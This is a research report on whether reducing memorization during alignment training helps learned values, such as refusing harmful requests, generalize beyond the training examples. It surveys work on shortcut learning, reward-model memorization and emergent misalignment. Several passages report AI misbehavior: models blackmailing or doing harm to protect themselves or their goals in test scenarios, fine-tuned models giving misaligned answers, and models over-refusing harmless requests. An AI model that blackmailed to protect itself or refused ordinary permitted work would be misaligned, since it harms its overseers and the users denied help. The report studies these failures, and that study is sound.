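# Does Reducing Memorization Make Learned Values Generalize More Robustly?

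## What memorization, generalization and a learned value mean

Alignment training is the part of building a language model in which developers try to make it behave well, for example by being honest or refusing to help with crimes. They mostly do this by training the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as it should. They hope the model will learn the value behind these examples and act on it in situations the examples don't cover. The model may instead store the examples, or learn a surface feature that happened to accompany good behavior in the training data but has nothing to do with why the behavior was good. Engineers know several ways to make a model store less of its training data. The question is whether a model without stored examples to fall back on would have to learn the value. Answering it requires defining some terms, because "memorization" has at least three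 meanings in the research literature, and one of the most troublesome failures fits none of them.

### The stages of training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn a piece of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no settled way of behaving.

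Midtraining comes between pretraining and the training on conversations, though the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any intermediate phase, typically with more specialized data than pretraining and more data than the final stage. In alignment research, the data are often synthetic documents, such as articles or stories about how an AI ought to behave. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce example responses to users, using the same next-token objective. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

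The training stages differ greatly in size. For OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists 22.4 terabytes of text for pretraining and 5.14 terabytes for midtraining. The later stages use 939,000 examples for SFT, 378,000 for training on preferences between responses, and 29,900 for RL.

### Loss, overfitting and two kinds of test

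Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model's predictions fit the data. For a language model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. A low loss on the training data is little evidence that the model generalizes, since it could have memorized that data. So researchers hold out a random part of the data from training and test the model on it as well. If performance keeps improving on the training data but gets worse on the held-out data, the model is overfitting.

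Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) give a clear example of overfitting in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They deliberately trained small models for 60 passes over the same text, and held-out accuracy began to fall at around the fifth pass. By the end, the models trained on news articles correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in their training articles and 31.1% in other articles. The usual remedy is regularization, meaning any pressure during training toward simpler or smaller changes. For example, weight decay steadily shrinks the parameters except where larger values reduce the loss, and early stopping ends training before overfitting sets in.

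But held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so they share its accidental patterns. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ in kind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but no better than chance when the shapes were in other positions. It had learned to use position and had learned nothing about what the shapes look like, and no held-out test could have revealed this.

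### Three senses of memorization

The most familiar sense of memorization is verbatim recall. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses the standard test, which gives the model the first part of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. Models also reproduce alignment data. When Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, it produced text very close to its own SFT examples. They conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts such reproduction at least tenfold. For example, one generated arithmetic question differed from its training original mainly in the wrong answer options, yet it scored 0.70 on a string-similarity scale where 0.9 is the usual threshold for memorization. A second model reproduced questions from its RL data word for word, which is surprising because RL does not directly reward a model for reproducing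 its prompts.

However, recall doesn't reliably show how a model produced its output. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking a model to count from 1 to 1,000. It will probably succeed even if it has never seen the full sequence.

Counterfactual memorization deals with this by asking how much worse the model does on an example when that example is missing from training. Zhang and colleagues define it as

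$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

where S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that results from training on it, and M is that model's accuracy on the example x. The first average runs over models that trained on x, the second over models that did not. To estimate it, they trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. An old news report in capital letters scored 0.65. A boilerplate notice about stock options, one of many near-copies, scored 0.04: the models predicted it well whether or not that particular copy was in the training set.

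The choice between these two senses can reverse a finding. Ghosh and colleagues tracked three strings from an artificial language in one training setup. Measured by recall, the model memorized the most frequent string first, at the sixth pass, and the rarest last, at the twelfth. The leave-one-out measure reversed the order, because a model can largely predict a frequent string from the patterns it shares with others and so depends less on having stored it.

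An information-theoretic sense comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, who count what a model holds about its dataset in bits and split the total in two. Let X be the dataset, Θ the true process that generates such data, and Θ̂ the trained model. H(X) is the entropy of X, roughly the number of bits it takes to describe it, and a vertical bar means "given". Everything the model holds about the dataset is then H(X) − H(X | Θ̂). Unintended memorization is the part that knowledge of the true process would not have supplied:

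$$\text{mem}_U = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat{\Theta})$$

The remainder is generalization. Nobody has access to the true process, so for ordinary text a reference model trained on far more data stands in for it. The negative log-probability of a text serves as its length in bits. If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 20, the trained model holds 40 bits of unintended memorization about that sentence. If the reference model needs no more bits than the trained model, the unintended memorization is zero. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training item that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A recall test would flag it as memorized, but a reference model that can do arithmetic needs few bits to encode the answer, so most of what the trained model holds about it counts as generalization.

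The last two senses are the useful ones for the question about values. In both, the model fits a training example using information specific to that example, so what it learns does not help with new ones.

### Three ways to fit the same requests

Consider a very small alignment dataset, in which each request carries the response that the developers want.

| Request | Label |
|---|---|
| How do I poison my neighbor's dog? | refuse |
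| How can I build a bomb that fits in a backpack? | refuse |
| How could I kill my business partner and get away with it? | refuse |
| How do I bake bread without yeast? | answer |
| What is the fastest train from Lyon to Turin? | answer |
| How do I get red wine out of a carpet? | answer |

A model can fit all six in at least three ways. It can store each request with its label. It can key on wording, and refuse whenever "poison", "bomb" or "kill" appears. Or it can judge harm, and refuse when an answer would help someone hurt somebody. The training loss is the same for all of them. New requests pull them apart:

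| New request | Wanted | Storing | Wording | Judging harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How could I poison a dinner guest? | refuse | no entry | refuse | refuse |
| How do I descale a kettle? | answer | no entry | answer | answer |
| How do I kill a program that has frozen? | answer | no entry | refuse | answer |
| Help me trick my grandmother into telling me her bank PIN. | refuse | no entry | answer | refuse |

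The first two rows are a held-out test, with the same sort of request as in training. The last two are out-of-distribution because violent words and harmful purposes no longer go together. Where the model has no stored entry for a request, it behaves as it did before the training.

Only storing the training examples is memorization. A model that relies on wording does generalize, and it does so perfectly on requests like the training ones. But wording is a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A model that relies on it can help with a fraud or refuse a harmless question (over-refusal). Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules in a similar way. Overfitting rules fail on held-out data similar to the training data, shortcuts work there but fail out of distribution, and the intended rule works in both cases.

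None of the three senses of memorization covers the shortcut. If there were ten thousand requests of this kind instead of six, a model that relies on wording would still refuse a bomb request after that request was deleted from its training data, so counterfactual memorization would be close to zero. A reference model trained on more requests from the same source could have learned the same keyword rule, in which case Morris and colleagues' formula counts the rule as generalization. The model could also follow the rule without being able to recite any request. Reducing memorization to zero by any of these measures could therefore leave the shortcut in place.

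There is good reason to doubt that a general pressure toward simple rules would remove the shortcut. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input and has a shorter description. A learner that prefers the shortest rule consistent with its data will therefore choose the shortcut. They trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One model was given the whole written working, where stray values can reveal the answer, and the other was given only the current subproblem. Both were at least 99.6% accurate on expressions no longer than those in training. At 1.25 to 1.5 times the training length, the first model's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the second's was 99.3%.

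Simplicity does not reliably count against storage either. Yang and colleagues' other example is a rule that accepts strings of zeros followed by equally many ones. Among all strings of up to four digits only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a list of those two can be shorter than a rule that counts. (They call the list a shortcut as well; in the terms used above it is memorization.)

That evidence comes from arithmetic and string-matching tasks, with models trained from scratch. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a lot of text about harm, so learning "refuse if this would hurt someone" may require a smaller change than it seems. The simplest rule depends on what the model has already learned, and for values, nobody can determine it in advance.

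### What would count as a learned value

A learned value is a tendency to act for a particular reason, and it shows in behavior that still follows that reason when wording, format and setting change. Training examples alone cannot establish which value a model has learned, because the same examples can support different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on identical statements of preference between cheeses. They had first trained one model on documents that explained those preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. On subjects unrelated to cheese, the first model then preferred cheaper items and the second endorsed pro-American positions.

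Good evidence therefore has to come from cases that differ from the training data and in which the reason and the surface feature call for opposite behavior, as with the frozen program and the grandmother's PIN. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used the agentic misalignment evaluation, a set of fictional scenarios that test whether a model acting as an agent will do harm to protect itself or its goal. Training on scenarios much like the evaluation lowered the rate of misbehavior there but not on separate automated audits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar limit. Documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs shifted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions close to those documents, but the average difference disappeared in more realistic tests of the model as an agent.

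A model's ability to recall a text is not evidence that it failed to learn the values in it. Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model trained on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how its model should behave) might memorize the text "without internalizing it". In their experiments, models with better factual recall of the constitution also tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less in the test scenarios. This is only partly reassuring, because the models also differed in how much document training they had received, which could have improved each of these results separately.

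*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses "alignment generalization" to mean how training a model on one value affects how far it follows other values. This report is instead about whether a single intended value carries over to new situations.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that measures that reduce memorization make the intended value generalize more robustly to situations unlike the training examples. The argument is, first, that a model that cannot store its examples one by one has to fit them through something they share and, second, that what they share is the value. The second step is the weak one because the requests in the table also share their wording.

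Memorization may also do less damage than it seems. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes "benign overfitting", in which a model memorizes the oddities of its training data but still follows the general pattern everywhere else. Ghosh and colleagues found that when their models had learned an artificial language best, they had already memorized some of the training strings, and in one language nearly all of them, so a model that had memorized nothing might have learned less.

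Four kinds of measures could apply the hypothesis by reducing memorization. Deduplication removes repeated and nearly repeated examples, so that the model doesn't train on any single request often enough to memorize it. Regularization discourages changing the model to fit a single example. It includes weight decay, early stopping and the KL penalty, a training penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model. Capacity limits leave less room for storage, which Morris and colleagues estimate at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Forgetting uses further training on other data to overwrite part of what the model has already stored, in the hope that the details of single examples are lost before the value is.

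## How memorizing exceptions can keep a shortcut in place

In the six-request dataset, violent wording and harmful purpose always went together, so a model could do equally well in training by relying on wording or by judging harm. Larger datasets usually include a few exceptions, such as harmless requests that use violent words and harmful requests that sound innocent. A model that relies on wording gets these wrong, so training on them could push it toward judging harm. But a model with enough capacity can memorize each exception and keep using the shortcut for everything else. This possibility is the best theoretical argument for reducing memorization.

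### A thousand requests with a hundred exceptions

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 requests, half of which the developers want refused. In 900 of them, wording and purpose agree. The other 100 are exceptions: 50 harmless requests with violent words, like the one about killing a frozen program, and 50 harmful requests without them, like the one about the grandmother's PIN. Three models would then score as follows:

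| Model | Training requests | New requests, same mix | New exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on wording | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Relies on wording and stores the 100 exceptions | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Judges harm | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two models do equally well on the training data, but the second fails on every new exception. Its score drops only ten points on an ordinary held-out test, which a developer might attribute to normal overfitting. Counterfactual memorization is more informative here than it was for the pure shortcut. Each exception scores 1, because the model gets it right only if it was in the training data, and each ordinary request scores 0.

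### Why the loss stops pushing

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, prove that ordinary training can produce the second of these models. They study a classifier that assigns each example a label y, which is +1 or −1. Each example also has a spurious attribute a, again +1 or −1. For the requests, y would be whether the purpose is harmful and a whether the wording is violent. The input has three parts:

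$$x = (x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon)$$

The core feature x_y depends only on the label, and the spurious feature x_a only on the attribute. The factor γ enlarges the spurious feature, so the model learns it faster. The last part, ε, is a list of d random numbers with standard deviation σ_ε. It differs for every example and does not depend on the label or the attribute, much like the incidental details that make each request unique. In the simulation, γ is 5 and the attribute agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. In the test data it agrees only half the time, so it does not help predict the label.

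The model is linear: it multiplies each part of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Training minimizes the average loss, with an amount of weight decay that shrinks toward zero. Theorem 2.2 of the paper states that, as the number of training examples n grows, the model classifies every training example correctly. Its prediction ŷ for a new example depends on the noise:

$$\sigma_\epsilon \to 0:\quad P(\hat{y} = y) \to 1$$

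$$\sigma_\epsilon > 0:\quad P(\hat{y} = a) \to 1$$

Without example-specific noise, the model predicts the true label. Adding the noise makes it predict the spurious attribute instead, so it gets every new exception wrong. This second result requires two further conditions. First, d must be much larger than log n, so that the noise in one example barely overlaps with the noise in another. Second, γ must be much larger than σ_ε√(d/m), so that the model learns the spurious feature first. Here m is the number of training examples in which the attribute agrees with the label.

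Each training example changes the weights in proportion to its error, the gap between the predicted probability and the label. The model learns the spurious feature early, which brings the error close to zero on the 90% of examples where the shortcut works. From then on, most of the change comes from the exceptions. If the examples have no noise of their own, the model can fit the exceptions only by relying more on the core feature. If they do, it can put weight on the particular noise in each exception, which corrects that prediction and hardly affects any other. The loss then approaches zero, so training no longer moves the model away from the shortcut.

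Some evidence suggests that real image classifiers store exceptions separately. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. When the researchers switched off the two or three channels (groups of artificial neurons) that mattered most, training accuracy on birds with the wrong background changed by up to 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for other birds. Test accuracy on birds with the wrong background stayed relatively stable, as expected if those channels held information about particular training pictures.

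But the theorem depends on two favorable assumptions. The core feature predicts the label perfectly, so a model that cannot store exceptions has a better rule to learn, and the labels contain no mistakes. In a separate regression experiment, Bayat and colleagues added errors to the training targets. With a little example-specific noise in the inputs, the model learned the true curve and fitted the errors as narrow spikes at the training points. Without that noise, it bent the whole curve to fit the errors and generalized badly. So if an alignment dataset contains inconsistent refusals, some memorization might protect the general rule.

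### Memorization-aware training

Bayat and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method. It does not limit storage. Instead, it uses predictions that cannot draw on storage to find out where the shortcut fails, in four steps:

1. Two helper models train on random halves of the data, in a way that encourages them to rely on the shortcut. Each predicts labels for the half it has not seen. These are the held-out predictions, written y^ho.
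2. The method checks how often each true label goes with each held-out prediction. It uses these frequencies to calibrate the predictions: $$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \sum_{y^{ho}} p(y \mid y^{ho})\, p(y^{ho} \mid x)$$
3. The main model gives each label a raw score, called a logit. During training, the method adds log p̄(y | x) to the logit for each label y.
4. It turns the shifted logits into probabilities and computes the usual loss against the true label.

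The request dataset shows why this should work. Helper models that rely on wording predict "refuse" for every request with violent words and are right 90% of the time, so the calibrated probabilities for such a request are 0.9 for refusing and 0.1 for answering. If the main model starts with equal logits for both, its loss after the shift is about 0.11 (−ln 0.9) on a bomb request and about 2.30 (−ln 0.1) on the request about the frozen program.

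The error is 0.1 on each ordinary request and 0.9 on each exception. The 900 ordinary requests therefore pull the model toward using the wording with a total strength of 90, and the 100 exceptions pull it away equally strongly. These pulls cancel because the shift already contains what the wording predicts, and the model would gain nothing by learning it again. But all 1,000 requests pull the model toward judging harm, with a total strength of 180.

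Bayat and colleagues tested the method on four standard datasets. Waterbirds has the birds and backgrounds described above. In CelebA, the model recognizes blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and hair color correlates with gender. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, the model judges whether a comment is toxic. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy. Researchers divide the test data into groups by label and spurious attribute, then report accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

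| Training | Group labels for validation? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Memorization-aware | Yes | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Ordinary | No | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Memorization-aware | No | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

None of these models had group labels for its training data. In the first two rows, the researchers used group labels in a separate validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop. In the last row, they inferred the groups from the helper models' mistakes. The gains are large for images and much smaller for text, and on CivilComments without group labels the gain is under one point. But with validation labels, average accuracy fell on three of the four datasets, including a drop from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds.

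It is less clear whether reduced memorization caused the improvement. On Waterbirds, the exceptions had lower estimated memorization scores after memorization-aware training than after ordinary training. But the method directly raises the loss on exceptions, and a model that has learned to recognize the bird can classify them without memorizing them. The lower scores could therefore be a result of better generalization rather than its cause.

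### What happens when a model can store less

A more direct test is to shrink the model so that it can memorize less. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of image classifiers while giving rare groups extra weight in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network could not fit all its training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit everything had a worst-group error above 60%, though their average error was lower. This seems to support the hypothesis only when rare groups get extra weight, since without it worst-group error was high at every size.

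An earlier paper explains why the extra weight matters. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared ordinary training with a method that minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. They ran both with standard regularization, which let the models fit nearly all the training data, and with early stopping, which did not. The worst-group test accuracies were:

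| Training minimizes | Regularization | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Standard | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group loss | Standard | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss | Early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Worst-group loss | Early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard regularization, the choice of objective made little difference on two of the datasets. A model that has memorized the exceptions has almost no training loss on any group, so minimizing worst-group loss can barely improve it. With early stopping, the objective mattered. When training minimized worst-group loss, the model had to learn something that worked for the exceptions. When training minimized average loss, the model failed to fit them, and on both image datasets it did worse than a model that was free to memorize. Strong weight decay had a similar effect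 on the image datasets.

The simple version of the hypothesis has a serious problem, because a model that cannot store the 100 exceptions doesn't have to learn to judge harm. It can instead get the exceptions wrong and stay at 90% accuracy on the training requests, as the first model in the opening table does. The theorem excludes this outcome because its model eventually fits all the training data. Alignment training often stops well before that point, so limiting storage would probably need to be combined with extra attention to the exceptions.

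Giving exceptions extra weight is not enough if the model can still memorize them, because once their loss reaches zero, multiplying it by ten has no effect. Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting the logits changes the solution training reaches, while reweighting changes only how it gets there. But they demonstrated this with a shift that grows with the model's weights, whereas their method uses a shift fixed in advance and also relies on early stopping.

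The 2020 paper also shows that a preference for storing fewer examples can favor the shortcut. Suppose that harm is hard to judge, so that a model relying on it would misjudge 200 of the 1,000 requests and have to store those. A model relying on wording has to store only 100. If both can fit all the data, the one that stores less is the one with the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. Let n be the number of examples, n_min the number of exceptions, σ² the size of the example-specific noise, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ constants. When the core feature is noisy enough and exceptions are rare enough, the summed squares of the weights satisfy

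$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le c_1^2 + \frac{c_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{c_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

Among solutions that fit all the data, training is biased toward the one with the smallest weights. Fitting the data with the shortcut takes larger weights as the number of exceptions grows, while fitting it with the core feature takes larger weights as the whole dataset grows. When exceptions are few, the shortcut needs smaller weights, so training favors it.

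Their remedy is to discard ordinary examples. If developers kept only 100 of the 900 ordinary requests, a model relying on wording would still have to store the 100 exceptions, which would now be half of the dataset. A model judging harm would misjudge about 40 of the 200 requests and have to store only those, so the preference for less storage would favor it. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the small network trained on all the data.

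Pretraining may also affect whether memorizing exceptions keeps a shortcut in place. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that under ordinary training, larger models did no worse on the worst-performing group, and larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) traced the robustness of pretrained language models to their ability to generalize from a few counterexamples in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. When counterexamples were very scarce, these models did as badly as models trained from scratch. A pretrained model presumably already represents the core feature well, so it may need to change less to use that feature for the exceptions than to memorize them. For large language models, the number and variety of exceptions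 could therefore matter more than the capacity to memorize them.

### Rare cases that need their own example

The exceptions so far all follow from a rule that the model could have learned from other examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers rare cases that do not. He models a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species seen from different angles. A few subpopulations are common, but most are rare, and many of the rare ones appear exactly once in a sample.

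Such a single example could come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all cases, in which case learning its label will help with later cases. Or it could be an outlier that will practically never recur. One example is not enough to tell these apart, so a learner that refuses to memorize outliers also loses the useful rare cases. Feldman proves that the expected error is at least

$$\text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples not fitted}]$$

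where opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve. The factor τ₁ is roughly the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once in the sample. In one numerical example, 50,000 samples come from 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum.

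Imagine an alignment dataset in which the example responses refuse every request for help deceiving others except one. In that one, a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband asks for a cover story to tell his family, and the response helps her. This example may represent a whole class of cases in which deception protects a victim, or it may be an annotator's mistake. A training method that suppresses whatever a single example teaches would suppress this lesson either way. If the developers wanted an exception for such cases, the model would then wrongly apply the rule against deception to them.

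Feldman's argument is weaker when the model can work out the rare case from everything else it has learned. He assumes that it often can't. That assumption seems wrong for the grandmother's PIN, because a model that judges harm needs no example of this particular fraud. For the woman in hiding, the right response depends on how the developers weigh honesty against protection, which the model may not be able to learn from pretraining. His argument is therefore strongest where values conflict and the developers have made a choice that others might not make.

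Feldman measures memorization by leaving an example out of training, so a label can count as memorized even if the example also helps the model learn about similar ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

As evidence that limiting memorization can lower accuracy, Feldman cites image classifiers trained with differential privacy, a technique that strictly limits the influence of any single example. On the SVHN dataset, these classifiers reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same models trained without the technique. But differential privacy adds noise to training, which can hamper learning in general, so lost memorization may not account for the whole difference. Feldman's theorem also concerns new cases from the same source as the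 training data, which is an easier test than applying a value in a different kind of situation. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), calls it unclear how well such results apply to more typical datasets.

### Evidence from language-model training

Apart from the regression experiment, all these results come from classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. An assistant writes open-ended responses, and its training data rarely comes with a list of shortcuts. The closest evidence from alignment data concerns reward models, which score responses and can provide the reward in reinforcement learning. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two datasets of human preferences between responses. To measure counterfactual memorization, they repeated the training on 25 subsets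 of each dataset, with every pair of responses included in 20 subsets and left out of five.

The results partly match the theory. The reward models generalized easily to pairs in which people preferred the longer response or the one that complied with the request, but they had to memorize pairs in which people preferred a shorter response or a refusal. On unseen pairs, they still scored longer and more compliant responses higher. An assistant trained against such a reward model could learn to be long-winded and too compliant, even though the reward model had fitted many examples in which people preferred brevity or refusal.

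But the reward models did not mainly memorize exceptions. The strongest predictor of memorization was how strongly the user preferred one response, so the models memorized many pairs that should have been easy. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the training objective rewards a model for widening its score margin on these pairs. Their findings are also correlations, and they did not limit storage to test whether the reward models would then judge new exceptions better.

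Other researchers have changed the training data or its weighting. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave less weight to preference pairs if the reward model's judgment changed after superficial edits that kept the meaning, and found that this made the reward model's preferences more robust. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts in either 10% or 90% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and two preference-based methods. Accuracy was often lower with the higher share, but in arithmetic it mostly held steady or rose slightly. They did not measure memorization, and their tasks were arithmetic, question answering and following formatting instructions, so their results provide little evidence about values.

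Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it behave badly in general (emergent misalignment). Mixing in examples of safe behavior suppresses this, but the bad behavior returns when a prompt resembles the bad-advice data. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) treat this as a shortcut, because in training that context appeared only with bad answers. To create exceptions, they copied half of the safe examples and added a sentence from a random fine-tuning prompt to each copy, leaving the safe answer unchanged. They kept the amount of data and computation the same. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of misaligned answers to prompts with that kind of context fell from 18.9% to 2.6% for security advice, from 41.9% to 6.1% for legal advice and from 58.2% to 12.8% for medical advice. The model had not simply memorized these exceptions, and it improved without any new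 limit on what it could memorize.

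## Refusals and preferences that follow surface features

Mai and Kaczér's result suggests that memorization may not have caused the shortcut. We can test this idea on other cases in which alignment training taught a model the wrong feature. If a model refuses harmless requests because it has memorized harmful ones, refusals should drop sharply as the wording differs more from the training examples, and more passes over the data should make refusals more frequent. If the model has instead learned a cue that many harmful requests share, refusals should appear early in training and continue when requests are reworded.

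### Harmless wording from harmful requests

A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless wording, such as the parts about getting help and making a video. A model trained to refuse the whole request may come to refuse those parts too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such parts refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and write a new version that kept those events but dropped the harm. If GPT-4o would not answer the new version, they tried again. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase each trigger at three levels. The first level changed the words but kept every object and action. The second could drop one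 object or action, and the third could drop several, which reduced the example to "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything. The training loss was a weighted sum:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{refusals}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{harmless}}$$

With α = 1, the model trains only on refusals. With α = 0.2, training puts most of the weight on helpful answers to harmless requests. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

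| Requests | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted triggers | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Memorized examples don't explain these numbers well. The triggers are not themselves training requests, and rewording them lowered refusals by less than one point. The model that had also trained on harmless requests refused even the loosest paraphrases 45.4% of the time.

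The fall from 100% to 96.4% is hard to interpret because a model trained only on refusals may refuse everything, and this experiment had no unrelated requests for comparison. Blanket refusal is plausible because in another of the paper's experiments, the same starting model trained on refusals plus about 22,000 ordinary instructions and then refused 95.8% of grade-school math problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. So the α = 1 results count against memorization, but they do not show that the model had learned particular triggers. The α = 0.2 results are better evidence of learned triggers, since refusals fell by 26 points as the content of the triggers disappeared.

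Xue and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 with a modified form of fine-tuning. At α = 0.2, the fine-tuned model refused 66.9% of the triggers and 31.7% of the loosest paraphrases. But before this training, the model refused 22.2% of the triggers and only 3.2% of those paraphrases, so some of the gap is probably because the paraphrases sounded more innocent to begin with.

They also compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads a text, in a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals. Among harmless requests from a dialogue dataset called Koala, the ones the model refused had hidden states closer to those of the triggers than the ones it answered did. This result would appear if the model responded to a cue that the refused requests share with the triggers, but also if it compared each new request with stored ones. A trigger also keeps most of the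 content of a harmful request, so the refused requests may be close to the triggers partly because they are close to the harmful requests themselves.

### When over-refusal appears

The timing of over-refusal is better evidence. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. While training the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), they tracked the total probability it gave to a list of typical refusals. For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. As the models learned to refuse harmful requests, they also refused more harmless requests that sounded harmful.

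Lu and colleagues explain this by how similar the requests are to the model. Training on a response y to a request x also changes the probability of y for another request x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

K is large when the parameter changes that alter the model's output on x also alter its output on x′. K between harmful requests and similar-sounding harmless ones was already high before the safety training and stayed roughly constant throughout it. The models were therefore likely to confuse the two kinds of request before they had seen any refusals to memorize. The measurement is rough, because it used only 25 requests of each kind and only the first token of the response.

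More passes over the data do not reliably make over-refusal worse. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for up to 12 passes to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other questions about politics. Later checkpoints sometimes refused fewer harmless requests, while giving more unsafe answers on general safety tests. Memorization might have reduced over-refusal here, since a model that has fitted the details of individual requests depends less on a broad tendency to refuse. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure memorization.

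Larger models can store more, but they do not consistently over-refuse more. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 harmless requests that sounded harmful and found no consistent relationship between size and over-refusal within model families. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complied with 78.4% of the requests, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 56.3%. This is weak evidence about the effect of capacity, because developers may train models of different sizes differently.

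GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both widely used at the time, each complied with fewer than half of the requests in *FalseReject*. However, the test was hard by design, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept a request only if at least one model in a validation pool had refused it. The same set of models refused an average of 40.5% of the *FalseReject* requests but only 12.1% of those in XSTest, an older handwritten test.

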